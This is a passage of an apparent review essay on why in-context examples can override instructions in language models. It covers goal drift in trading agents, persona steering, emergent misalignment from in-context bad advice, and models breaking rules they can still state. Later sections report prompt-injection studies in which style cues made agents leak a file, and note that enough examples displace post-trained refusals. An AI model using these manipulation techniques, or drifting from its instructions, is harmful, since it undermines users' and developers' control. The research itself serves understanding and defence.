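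Simhi and colleagues then looked for the same persistence inside the models. They averaged the activations for replies with a behaviour and for replies without it, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but 6 to 14 degrees for false answers, and behaviours with wider angles tended to be more persistent (a rank correlation of 0.78). When a model changed its behaviour, its activations turned through only 77% of the angle on average, as if some of the old state remained.

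They call this a geometric trap. But shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence while leaving the angles almost the same, so a wide angle alone cannot trap a model. The incomplete turn is also ambiguous, because models may change their behaviour mainly on borderline questions, which could produce intermediate activations whatever came before them.

When an agent's call to a tool fails, the software normally adds the call and the error message to the transcript so that the model can correct itself. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this made six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, more likely to repeat the failed call. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the one that had failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The presence of the call's wording in the transcript accounted for 83% of the effect,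 whatever the error message said. This looks more like copying by induction heads than like a whole task staying active.

A model can also repeat a failed call that is no longer in the transcript. When Gumaan let a model with half a billion weights act freely, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting each failure from the transcript raised that share to 80%. The model then received the same prompt as before, and because it always chose the most likely token, it produced the same call.

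Arike and colleagues studied larger agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. In one experiment, the agents had to pursue profit and then return to their main goal of reducing emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted from the main goal, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted. The researchers then replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower by almost every measure, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause.

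In a further test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text. Agents drifted more when there were more of these replies. The researchers regard this as only suggestive evidence that agents match the patterns in their context, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies the gibberish cannot trade, which counts as drift even though the agent isn't pursuing the old goal.

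Menon and colleagues had models from 2025 maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models changed course immediately. Qwen3-235B consistently failed to switch, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it acted without reasoning first. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. The new goal replaced the old one at the top of the prompt and no message announced the change, so the models that kept maximising profit may have inferred what the user wanted from their own earlier actions.

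### How closely this resembles inertia in people

Models most closely resemble people in how they recover through practice. People often get faster as a new task repeats, and the transformers in Rød's experiment improved as new examples arrived. The conversation studies tested only the first answer after a switch, so they did not measure recovery. Agents do not always recover. In the inherited-drift test by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. Each wrong step by an agent adds another example of the old behaviour, whereas the new examples in Rød's experiment were always correct.

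Evidence that more recent examples have more influence is mixed. Simhi and colleagues found that the previous reply had much more influence than those two or three turns back, but the previous question was also usually the most similar to the current one. When Gumaan moved the failed call to before several successful steps, the log-probability of repeating it fell by only 0.88, compared with an average total effect of 17. Researchers have tested this more directly by moving a single wrong demonstration through the prompt or by putting safety demonstrations last.

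Advance notice only partly helps models, as is true of people. When Sinha and colleagues added a phrase to signal the new topic, all ten models got better at detecting the change. But some still carried over old turns almost as often as before, and Gemma 3 did so more often in one set of conversations. Letting a model reason before it answers may be closer to giving a person time to prepare, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 change goals.

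Other results fit this view less well. For people, interference is worst when the same stimulus suits both tasks, but Kawarada and colleagues found the largest drops in performance when a text task was followed by a question about an image, which is hard to mistake for another example of the text task. People's switch costs also disappear after a trial on which they withheld their response, but models show interference even when researchers supply all the earlier answers, as Gupta's and Kawarada's groups did.

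Defenders of the view can answer this last objection. If the text is identical, a transformer has the same activations whether it wrote an answer or only read it, so performing a task could not leave any more trace than reading the same answers. They can also say that the view doesn't depend on the interference fading with time, only on old examples interfering until new ones displace them.

That reply makes the view harder to distinguish from a simple count of examples. Changing only the order of a fixed set of examples from two tasks would help to separate inertia from a count, but none of these studies did this. None of them put neutral text between the old task and the new one either, or looked for the suppression that slows people when they return to a task they have just left.

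## The view that examples are evidence about the behaviour expected

If the number of examples matters more than their order, the model may be treating them as evidence of the behaviour expected. On this view, a model infers which task or character is producing the text and continues accordingly. Training sets the initial probability of each candidate, and each example then raises or lowers it. When examples displace an instruction, the inference is working correctly, because most of the evidence in the conversation favours behaviour that conflicts with the instruction.

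Pretraining encourages such inferences. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains, texts by a single speaker share traits, values and style, so a model that infers these can predict the speaker's words more accurately. The Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues develops this idea. As Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) describe it in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a model constantly identifies the persona that best suits its context. Post-training makes the helpful Assistant the default persona, and a refusal, in these terms, is what the model predicts the Assistant would say. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) considers whether drift from the Assistant into other characters could explain some unusual behaviour.

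### How the evidence adds up

Suppose there are only two candidates: an assistant that obeys the instruction to answer "USA", and one that always answers "EU". Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the second:

odds after the examples = odds before × P(examples | always "EU") / P(examples | obeys)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds that the assistant is not the obedient kind start at 1 to 999. If an obedient assistant writes "EU" by mistake one time in ten and the other kind writes it nine times in ten, each "EU" multiplies the odds by nine. After three examples they are 729 to 999, a probability of 42%, and after four they are 6,561 to 999, or 87%. The examples add evidence against obedience without making the instruction weaker or harder to find. Unless the starting odds are exactly zero, enough examples will always overcome them.

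The application of this reasoning to in-context learning goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their illustration is a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the start of a third sentence, "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Short biographies often move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that has inferred that type of text, or "concept", knows what comes next. Its prediction is an average over all the concepts it learned in pretraining:

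P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The difficulty is that real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues therefore compared each rival concept θ with the right one, θ*, using the average log-likelihood ratio over n examples:

r = (1/n) × log [ P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*) ]

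The evidence multiplies the rival's weight, relative to the right concept's, by e^(nr). If r settles at a negative value, that weight shrinks towards zero as the number of examples, n, grows, leaving only the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. Longer examples help because the questions, as well as the answers, contain information about the concept.

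The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, that the model has learned this mixture perfectly, and that the task in the prompt is one of those in the mixture. Small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on such text learned from examples, and this depended on the text having underlying concepts. The networks were also sensitive to the order of the examples.

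Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the idea into a formula for how performance improves with examples. If a model knows several tasks, then

P(next example | n examples) = Σ ρₘ × Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘ × Pₘ^(Kn)

where ρₘ is the prior probability of task m, Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to one example, and K adjusts for how informative the examples are. By fitting the formula to a model's results, a researcher can estimate whether post-training has changed the model's priors or its knowledge of the tasks.

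Arora and colleagues first tried this on small models trained on five equally common tasks. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. They then trained the models further on one of the five tasks. Small amounts of this training strongly changed the priors but not the models' knowledge of the tasks. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs instead changed more of that knowledge, and the formula then fitted less well.

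They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without post-training. Post-training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability of the harmful task still levelled off at a high value in both versions. If this holds generally, ordinary post-training increases the number of examples needed to displace a refusal but does not stop enough examples from displacing it.

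The formula's success gives the Bayesian view only limited support. When Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 5% of each small model's curve, it predicted the rest better than three formulas with no Bayesian basis, including the power law Anil and colleagues had used for many-shot jailbreaks. On seven real models, however, most of the differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it. Some other researchers think working through examples is more like a small amount of further training.

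### A model of belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) extended the same account to steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They wanted a single equation to predict the effect of any combination of examples and steering.

Take a persona c, and let c′ stand for all behaviour that does not fit it. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

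log [ P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) ] = log [ P(c) / P(c′) ] + log [ P(x | c) / P(x | c′) ]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, b, and the second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that does not fit a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. Every example in their prompts fits the persona, so N examples leave the log-likelihood of c unchanged and lower that of c′ by an amount proportional to N.

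The evidence would then grow in a straight line, as it did in the "EU" calculation, but real models learn more slowly. Earlier studies had found that a model's error on the nth example falls roughly as A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Bigelow and colleagues use the sum of these terms as the total evidence:

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [ A / (1 − α) ] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

Later examples therefore add less than earlier ones. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice the evidence. Bayes' rule alone would not produce this discount, since it counts independent examples in full. One could defend the discount by arguing that the examples are not independent, since a second answer from the same assistant reveals less than the first. In practice, Bigelow and colleagues choose the α that best fits the results.

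For steering, they assume that a model's activations are a sum of directions, one for each concept and roughly at right angles to one another. The log odds of a concept rise in proportion to how much of its direction is present. Adding the direction with strength m therefore changes the log odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Because the change is the same for every prompt, they treat it as a change in the prior. The full model is

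log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

At the crossover point the two sides are equally likely, so the log odds are zero and γN^(1−α) = −(am + b). Solving for N gives

N* = [ −(am + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

If am + b is positive, the model already favours the persona without any examples, and there is no crossover.

Suppose γ is 1.5 and α is 0.5, so that N examples provide 1.5√N of evidence. With b = −6 and no steering, the crossover comes when √N = 6/1.5 = 4, or at 16 examples. Steering that subtracts 3 from the log odds moves the crossover to (9/1.5)² = 36 examples. With b = −12 and no steering, the crossover comes at (12/1.5)² = 64 examples. The table gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona in each case.

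| Examples | b = −6, no steering | b = −6, steering subtracts 3 | b = −12, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 36 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% |

In the first case, the probability rises from 5% to 95% between 4 and 36 examples, even though each example adds less evidence than the one before. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly without an abrupt change in the underlying belief. The prior odds against the persona are much higher in the third case, at about 160,000 to 1 compared with about 400 to 1 in the first, yet it needs only four times as many examples.

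### How well it predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the language model answered yes or no to whether it would make each one. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with between 7 and 9 billion weights, and tested 0 to 128 examples and 29 steering strengths. At each setting they averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples.

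They then fitted a, b, γ and α for each persona, leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting the results at those strengths. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. The correlations were similar for the other two models, except that Qwen's was 0.91 for crossover points.

A high correlation is fairly easy to get when many of the results are close to 0 or 1, so the crossover points are a harder test. The researchers tested the fit on held-out steering strengths, but not on held-out large numbers of examples. Their results are therefore good evidence that examples and steering add together, but weaker evidence that the curve keeps its shape beyond 128 examples. Very strong steering pushed answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini.

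Several objections concern how narrow the tests were. The main models were small, but the equation worked equally well on Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples. The main tasks offered only two answers, but the correlation was 0.96 in a further task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. Even in that task, the steering was only between the normal labels and the swapped ones. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models readily express anyway, such as an interest in science.

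Another problem is that the equation describes averages over many prompts. Bigelow and colleagues compare this with findings that people's individual judgements can be poor while the average of many is close to ideal. That may justify using the equation to describe a model's overall behaviour, but the equation is little help to a developer who needs to know whether a particular conversation will lead the model to adopt the behaviour in its examples.

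The main tests included no instruction to behave differently, so the resistance to the personas came from training alone. The obvious extension is to treat an instruction as further evidence that lowers the log odds by a fixed amount. A firmer instruction would then delay the crossover point but not prevent it.

### Whether the order of examples should matter

The only thing about the examples that enters the equation is their number, which assumes that they are interchangeable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of that assumption. They imagine a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. A language model could predict the result for patient 51 immediately. Or it could make up results for patients 51 to 99, one after another, and then predict patient 100. The made-up results contain no new information,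 so over many repetitions the average prediction should be the same:

P(result n+1 = z | first n results) = P(result n+k = z | first n results)

Any Bayesian reasoner has this property, known as the martingale property, when the order of the data carries no information. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held when the models generated short runs of results, but in some settings their predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian inference requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

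The failure matters for agents because they constantly read their own earlier outputs. An ideal reasoner that sampled from its own predictions might settle into one habit on a single run, but reading its own outputs should not make any habit more common on average across many runs.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break the rule but argue that this makes their predictions only slightly worse. They measure how much worse a model predicts than an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and split the shortfall into two parts. One part remains after averaging the model's predictions over every order of the examples, and the other comes from using a single order. After 256 random zeros and ones, the total shortfall was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight version. By comparison, the result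 of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to a count of how often each digit had appeared, especially when there were few examples.

However, these were strings of digits, and effects on particular prompts can be large even when the average penalty is small. At the crossover point, a change of order that shifted the log odds by 1 would move the probability from 50% to 73%.

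Another reply is that order is often informative. Chlon and colleagues limit their argument to cases where it is not, which excludes most conversations, because a later request usually replaces an earlier one. A good reasoner that expected the subject to change would give more weight to recent examples, so order effects are compatible with the evidence view. But the extra influence of recent examples was supposed to distinguish inertia from inference, and it cannot do so if both views allow it.

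### When a few examples imply a whole character

If examples are evidence about a character, a few narrow ones should affect behaviour on subjects they don't cover, since someone who gives reckless advice about money is probably careless about other things too. Researchers had already seen a similar effect in training, called emergent misalignment, where teaching a model one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in a prompt can have the same effect, and attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context.

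Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of bad advice about either risky investments or extreme sports, then asked it 35 unrelated questions on topics such as philosophy and creative writing. When the prompt presented the advice as demonstrations of an assistant answering questions, and ended with a blank for the next answer, 28.6% of the new answers were misaligned after the investment examples and 31.4% after the sports examples. When the prompt presented the same advice as documents to consult, the figures were 1.1% and 1.4%.

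The evidence view explains this difference well. Demonstrations are evidence of what kind of assistant is answering, whereas a document is evidence only that somebody wrote it. Question-and-answer pairs labelled as bad examples also had no effect, so the question-and-answer format alone was not responsible.

Other results are harder for this view to explain. The assistant's own earlier turns should be even better evidence of its character. Yet when Liu and colleagues put the bad advice there, at most 4.8% of answers were misaligned, unless the prompt also asked the model to continue in the same way. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents, and several smaller open models showed no consistent difference even with 128 examples. A much stronger prior for the Assistant in these models could explain this, but testing that explanation would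 require measuring the prior separately. In Gemini, the effect of the investment examples was strongest with two to eight of them, then weakened as the model began to refuse more often. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, more examples of the same kind can never reduce the odds. A Bayesian explanation of the decline would need a third hypothesis, perhaps that the user is trying to manipulate the model, which a long run of bad advice makes more plausible.

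Harmless facts can also lead a model to answer as a particular character. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 facts about the life of a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin, written as questions and answers that didn't name the person. They asked the model for its name, birthplace, era and so on. Averaged over 15 characters, the model answered in character 0.3% of the time after four facts, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. When a system prompt directly described the character, the rate was 100%.

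The average of 50% is misleading, because the rate was between 80% and 100% for the more famous characters and zero for the more obscure ones. This fits the idea of a prior, since a model's training data contains far more about famous people. It also shows that a smooth average curve can be made up of very different individual curves.

The model may have taken the questions and answers as a request to play Darwin, rather than concluding that it was Darwin. In that case, it was still the obedient Assistant throughout. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation. They found that bad advice in documents or in the assistant's earlier turns had a large effect on Gemini when the prompt included that request to continue, but little effect otherwise. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict this.

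Sturgeon and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. They tested the probes on claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". After the biographical examples, the model's activations still represented these claims much like other false ones, with only a small shift towards true ones. This suggests that the model plays a part without adopting the character's beliefs, although the probes may be detecting how plausible a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true.

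This is a problem for the idea that examples change who the model takes itself to be. It is less of a problem for the broader view that examples are evidence about the behaviour expected, because a model that decides the user wants it to play a role has also inferred this from the examples. This seems to have happened in the Hermes trial in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, where the model decided that the user must have wanted French.

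The trial in which the model worked out "USA" but wrote "EU" is a bigger problem. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer equals the model's belief in the concept behind it. Their equation therefore cannot distinguish a model that failed to infer the right task from one that inferred it but failed to act on it, since both could produce the same curve.

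## The view that the instruction is understood but stops guiding the output

At the ninth turn of a test conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product that costs more than $50. Eight turns later it recommended Sony headphones and mentioned that they cost $349. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), which reports the case, found that rules containing a number accounted for 63% of all failures on logical rules.

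One explanation is that the model understood the rule and could have repeated it, but didn't use it when choosing the headphones. A similar failure in people is called goal neglect.

Under this explanation, the rule need not fade, and the model could probably answer a question about it correctly at any point. But a request for headphones does not mention the price limit, so the attention heads have to retrieve it from earlier in the context. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's choice of its next sub-goal in a coding task to a small set of attention heads. In one account the paper describes, the model repeatedly retrieves its goal from the task text and compares it with the progress so far. If models work this way, a single failed retrieval could result in headphones that break the price limit, even if the model could state the rule a moment later.

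### Taking the contrary examples away

If this view is right, models should sometimes stop following instructions even when the conversation contains only neutral text or unrelated work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model told to answer "USA" obeys 95% of the time with no history, 90% after neutral text and 30% after "EU" answers. Neutral text would then account for only 5 of the 65 points lost, so this view would explain little of the drop. If neutral text alone lowered the rate to 40%, the view would explain most of it.

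Adding text that asks nothing of the model seems to have little effect on whether it follows an instruction. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent that reads a file of standing instructions when it starts. One line in the file told the agent to put a particular comment at the start of every function it wrote or changed. Without that line, it never did so. When McMillan padded the file with other project guidance to 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines, the agent complied for 60%, 65%, 68% and 64% of functions, respectively. Moving the line from the top of the file to the bottom made no detectable difference. Much longer files might still reduce compliance, since 500 lines is short for a current model.

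In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each and asked for a proposal. In one condition, the user wrote only "Continue" for several turns. Other models scored the final proposals from 0 to 4 for how well they kept to the constraints. The average was 3.77 for proposals written in a single reply and 3.66 for those written after the "Continue" turns.

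Even that small gap may come from a difference in judges. Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the single replies, but GPT-5.4 scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals after the neutral turns. GPT-5.4 generally scored Sonnet 0.81 points lower than Opus did, which would lower the seven-model average by 0.12, slightly more than the whole gap.

Irrelevant text can lower a model's performance more when the model has to find something in it. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested four models on finding clauses in legal contracts. Their average score fell from 74 to 48 out of 100 when the number of passages in the prompt rose from one to fifty. However, the models were failing to find information rather than failing to follow an instruction.

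### Adding unrelated work

Giving a model another task appears to weaken its adherence to an earlier instruction more than adding filler text does. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether a model acts on a standing constraint when a later message makes it relevant. Nearly all models did much worse when that message also contained a distracting request, and GPT-4o's score on one measure fell by as much as 73 points.

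In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added unrelated questions to prompts that set a formatting rule, such as a request for an essay in capital letters. A program checked whether each reply obeyed the rule. Three models obeyed it 86% to 89% of the time without added questions. Adding one trivia question lowered this rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, and adding five arithmetic problems lowered it by 17 to 20.

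The absence of disobedient examples in the prompts seems to make this good evidence for neglect, but the added questions also made some of the rules ambiguous. If the user asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds an arithmetic problem, a model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and then solve the problem. The program would count that as a failure because it checked the whole reply.

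The results by type of rule fit this suspicion. Compliance fell most for rules about how a reply should end, dropping 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the prompt included one arithmetic problem. It hardly fell for bans on commas or particular words, which a model can easily apply to everything it writes. Mittal attributes the difference to delay, since a model can act on a ban at every word but cannot act on a rule about the ending until it gets there. Both explanations could be right, and the experiment cannot separate them with only six prompts for each type of rule.

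Compliance also did not fall steadily with the amount of work. DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, but their compliance dropped sharply at five.

Gupta, Liu and Zou found that extra work had only small effects on models' performance on maths problems. Five open models solved 88% of the problems with no side task, and between 82% and 89% when they also had to remember three words, count keywords or do some arithmetic. Irrelevant material reduced accuracy most when it suggested a rival answer. In puzzles where the model had to infer a hidden rule from examples, each irrelevant puzzle illustrated another possible rule, and accuracy fell faster than in the other tasks. This favours competition between possible answers over a general loss of control as the explanation, although the experiments measured correct answers rather than obedience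 to instructions.

### When lapses become examples

An agent's lapses stay in its context, so it may first neglect an instruction and then keep breaking it by imitating its own earlier output. McMillan found that the odds of Claude Code adding the required comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each function it wrote in a session. From a starting rate of 75%, compliance would fall to about 63% after ten more functions. McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data and says the finding needs replication.

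Compliance fell steeply when the agent built an analytics dashboard but showed no overall downward trend when it added a login system. In the dashboard task, compliance in files containing interface components fell from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. An agent that copied the style of its own earlier components would produce this pattern, because each component without the comment would be an example for the next.

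Existing code may have the same influence. The agent wrote the required comments for only 45% of functions when it reorganised an existing sidebar whose code had none, compared with 71% when it built the dashboard from scratch. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan draws no general conclusion from them. A better test would be to add every missing comment before the agent writes its next function. If compliance still declined, the agent's own lapses could not be the cause.

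An earlier study, *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024), directly tested the effect of a model's own errors. It used the n-back task, in which a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. The models also had to name that earlier letter, which showed whether they were doing the task in the instructions or a different one. Before each test, they received the instructions and a worked example 24 letters long.

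On the 2-back task, Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time, Gemma 2 27B 57% and Qwen 1.5 14B 9%. A low score could mean that a model misunderstood the task or that it lost track of it. To tell which, Hu and Lewis compared the probabilities that each model gave to complete sets of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back answers. Qwen gave the 1-back answers the highest probability despite the instructions and the worked example, so it had apparently never understood the task. Gemma gave the 2-back answers the highest probability, but about halfway through the letters it began to give more 1-back answers than 2-back ones.

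Hu and Lewis then wrote part of Gemma's answer history themselves. The more 1-back answers they planted, the more 1-back answers Gemma gave later. Planting correct answers did not strengthen the correct task as much. So Gemma's drift seems to depend largely on contrary examples, although something else must have caused its first errors.

### Rivals other than examples

Even when a prompt contains no contrary examples, a trained habit or another request can oppose an instruction. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) set six models' reasoning modes to off or to the lowest setting and told the models to give the final answer without any reasoning. Visible reasoning still appeared in 62% of replies to open-ended maths problems, but in only 0.12% of replies to yes/no questions.

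The instruction still had some effect, since the figures without it were 99.69% and 5.15%. However, obeying it reduced accuracy on the maths problems by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning mode was fully off. The instruction therefore likely competes with a habit of working through hard problems, which training probably rewarded because it leads to correct answers. Similarly, in the Stroop network of Cohen and his co-authors, a strong habit overrides an instruction that is too weak. Despite the name Lei and colleagues chose, this is not task-set inertia, because the prompt contained no earlier task.

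In Kruthof's main condition, the user made a series of new requests, asking the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. The average score for keeping to the constraints fell to 3.45. Opus judged both these proposals and the single replies, so a change of judge cannot explain the drop. But a request for another component gives a model a reason to stretch a limit, and the model may have given the latest request more weight than the original brief.

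Sometimes a model follows the instruction but does worse at the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that its own correct answer already met, such as its length or method, so obeying them should have required no change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91% of the problems again, and GPT-4.1-mini only 76%. In another test, on maths problems with up to 16 required keywords, eight models met over 94% of the requirements on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

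Qi and colleagues tried to rule out prompt length as the cause of the lower accuracy by rewording maths problems to make them longer without adding constraints. Six models solved 93% to 98% of the longer versions, compared with 87% to 91% when they had constraints to follow. Length accounted for 6.8 points of Qwen2.5-14B's 9.7-point drop, although Qi and colleagues call its effect negligible.

They also measured how much attention the models' last four layers gave to the constraints. The models attended to the constraints more in failed answers than in successful ones, especially near the end. One would expect the opposite if instructions lose influence because attention drifts away from them. This does not show that attention caused the failures, since a model might attend to the constraints more after it has already gone wrong. It does show that a model can attend closely to an instruction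 and still produce a bad answer.

### How closely this resembles goal neglect in people

The clearest resemblance is that models can state the rules they break. Before the final proposal, Kruthof copied each conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate its objective, constraints and forbidden moves. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. With Opus as judge, the share of proposals that did not fully meet a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

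Opus described 91% of these failures as stretching a constraint, so the higher figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Human raters found an outright violation in 37% of the proposals written under pressure and in 8% of those written in a single reply. Claude Code also sometimes acknowledged an instruction and then broke it. In the sessions where it explicitly mentioned the required comment, it still left the comment out of 28% of functions.

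The number of rules seems to matter less for models than for people. In Duncan's experiments, extra instructions made people neglect a rule even when those instructions did not apply. In the nearest equivalent for models, McMillan added hundreds of lines of other guidance without reducing compliance. In Kruthof's experiment, the number of constraints did not predict how far a model drifted from them, though it ranged only from five to eight.

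Mittal found that models were much less likely to satisfy every rule as the number of rules rose. That would happen even if the rules did not interfere with one another. If a model follows each of five rules 88% of the time, independently, it will follow all five only 0.88⁵, or 53%, of the time. A fall in compliance with each individual rule as more were added would be evidence of neglect.

General ability helps in some tests but not others. GPT-5.4 kept to the constraints best in Kruthof's study, and the strongest models in the n-back study kept doing the task. But in McMillan's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, complied 13 points less often than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. In Mittal's tests, the reasoning model o4-mini lost more compliance than Llama 3.3 70B. Experiments with contrary examples also show only a weak link between compliance and benchmark scores.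 These studies compare two to eight models that differ in training as well as ability, whereas Duncan's group compared 88 people on the same test of fluid intelligence.

The timing is partly similar in people and models. People's neglect appears in the first few attempts and then stays stable. In Kruthof's experiment, adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn. Half of the Claude Code sessions with at least one lapse had their first by the fourth function, but the decline on the dashboard task continued long after that.

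### What a restatement can show

Kruthof's models still had the brief in their context when they restated it, so they could largely copy the text, which transformers do well. A model could copy a constraint without using it to write a proposal. Participants in Duncan's experiments had to state the rules from memory, so a model's correct answer is weaker evidence than theirs that it represented the rules while it worked.

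Defenders of the neglect view can reply that they claim only that the rule was available and went unused, not that it was active during the task. If the model restates the rule accurately, that supports the claim that the rule was available, because it rules out the possibility that the rule had dropped out of the input or that the model could no longer find it.

A model can repeat a constraint perfectly and still misjudge whether its proposal satisfies it, in which case the failure is one of understanding rather than neglect. To test for this, an experimenter could give the same model its finished proposal in a new conversation and ask whether it meets each constraint. If the model identified the breach, the result would fit the neglect view much better than if it did not.

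Models seem to have trouble recognising breaches. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus did on Kruthof's four-point scale. Human raters and a model judge also checked 486 individual constraints. The humans found 61 that the proposals had stretched or violated, and the model found 26.

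## The view that models give too little weight to who is speaking

The explanations so far treat a prompt as a collection of tasks, evidence or rules, regardless of who supplied them. According to the fourth view, in-context examples can override instructions because models also give too little weight to the source of the text. Training has taught models some cues for ranking the application builder's rules, the user's request, a web page and a planted assistant reply by authority. When those cues mislead a model, text with no authority can override text that has it. A model that reliably tracked sources would resist text with no authority, however much of it the prompt contained.

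### How a model tells one speaker from another

Ye and colleagues tested which cues models use to tell who is speaking. They put each of a set of ordinary web text passages between the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, assistant and the model's private reasoning. They then trained probes to identify the role from the model's activations. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations.

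Ye and colleagues applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation placed between user markers. They also relabelled the user's side of 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, so its style had much more effect than its label.

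The probes also predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same while the surrounding words varied. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command's probe score for user text was lowest, and 70% of the time when it was highest. In a different test, the researchers reworded injected text so that it kept its argument but no longer sounded like a trusted role. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

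Position is another cue. A passage registered less as system text the further into the prompt it came, and adding system markers did not change this. Ye and colleagues think this explains why system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

However, this kind of probe measures only one direction in the activations, and a model could encode the marker in another. Behavioural tests are needed to show whether the marker affects what the model does.

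### The instruction hierarchy

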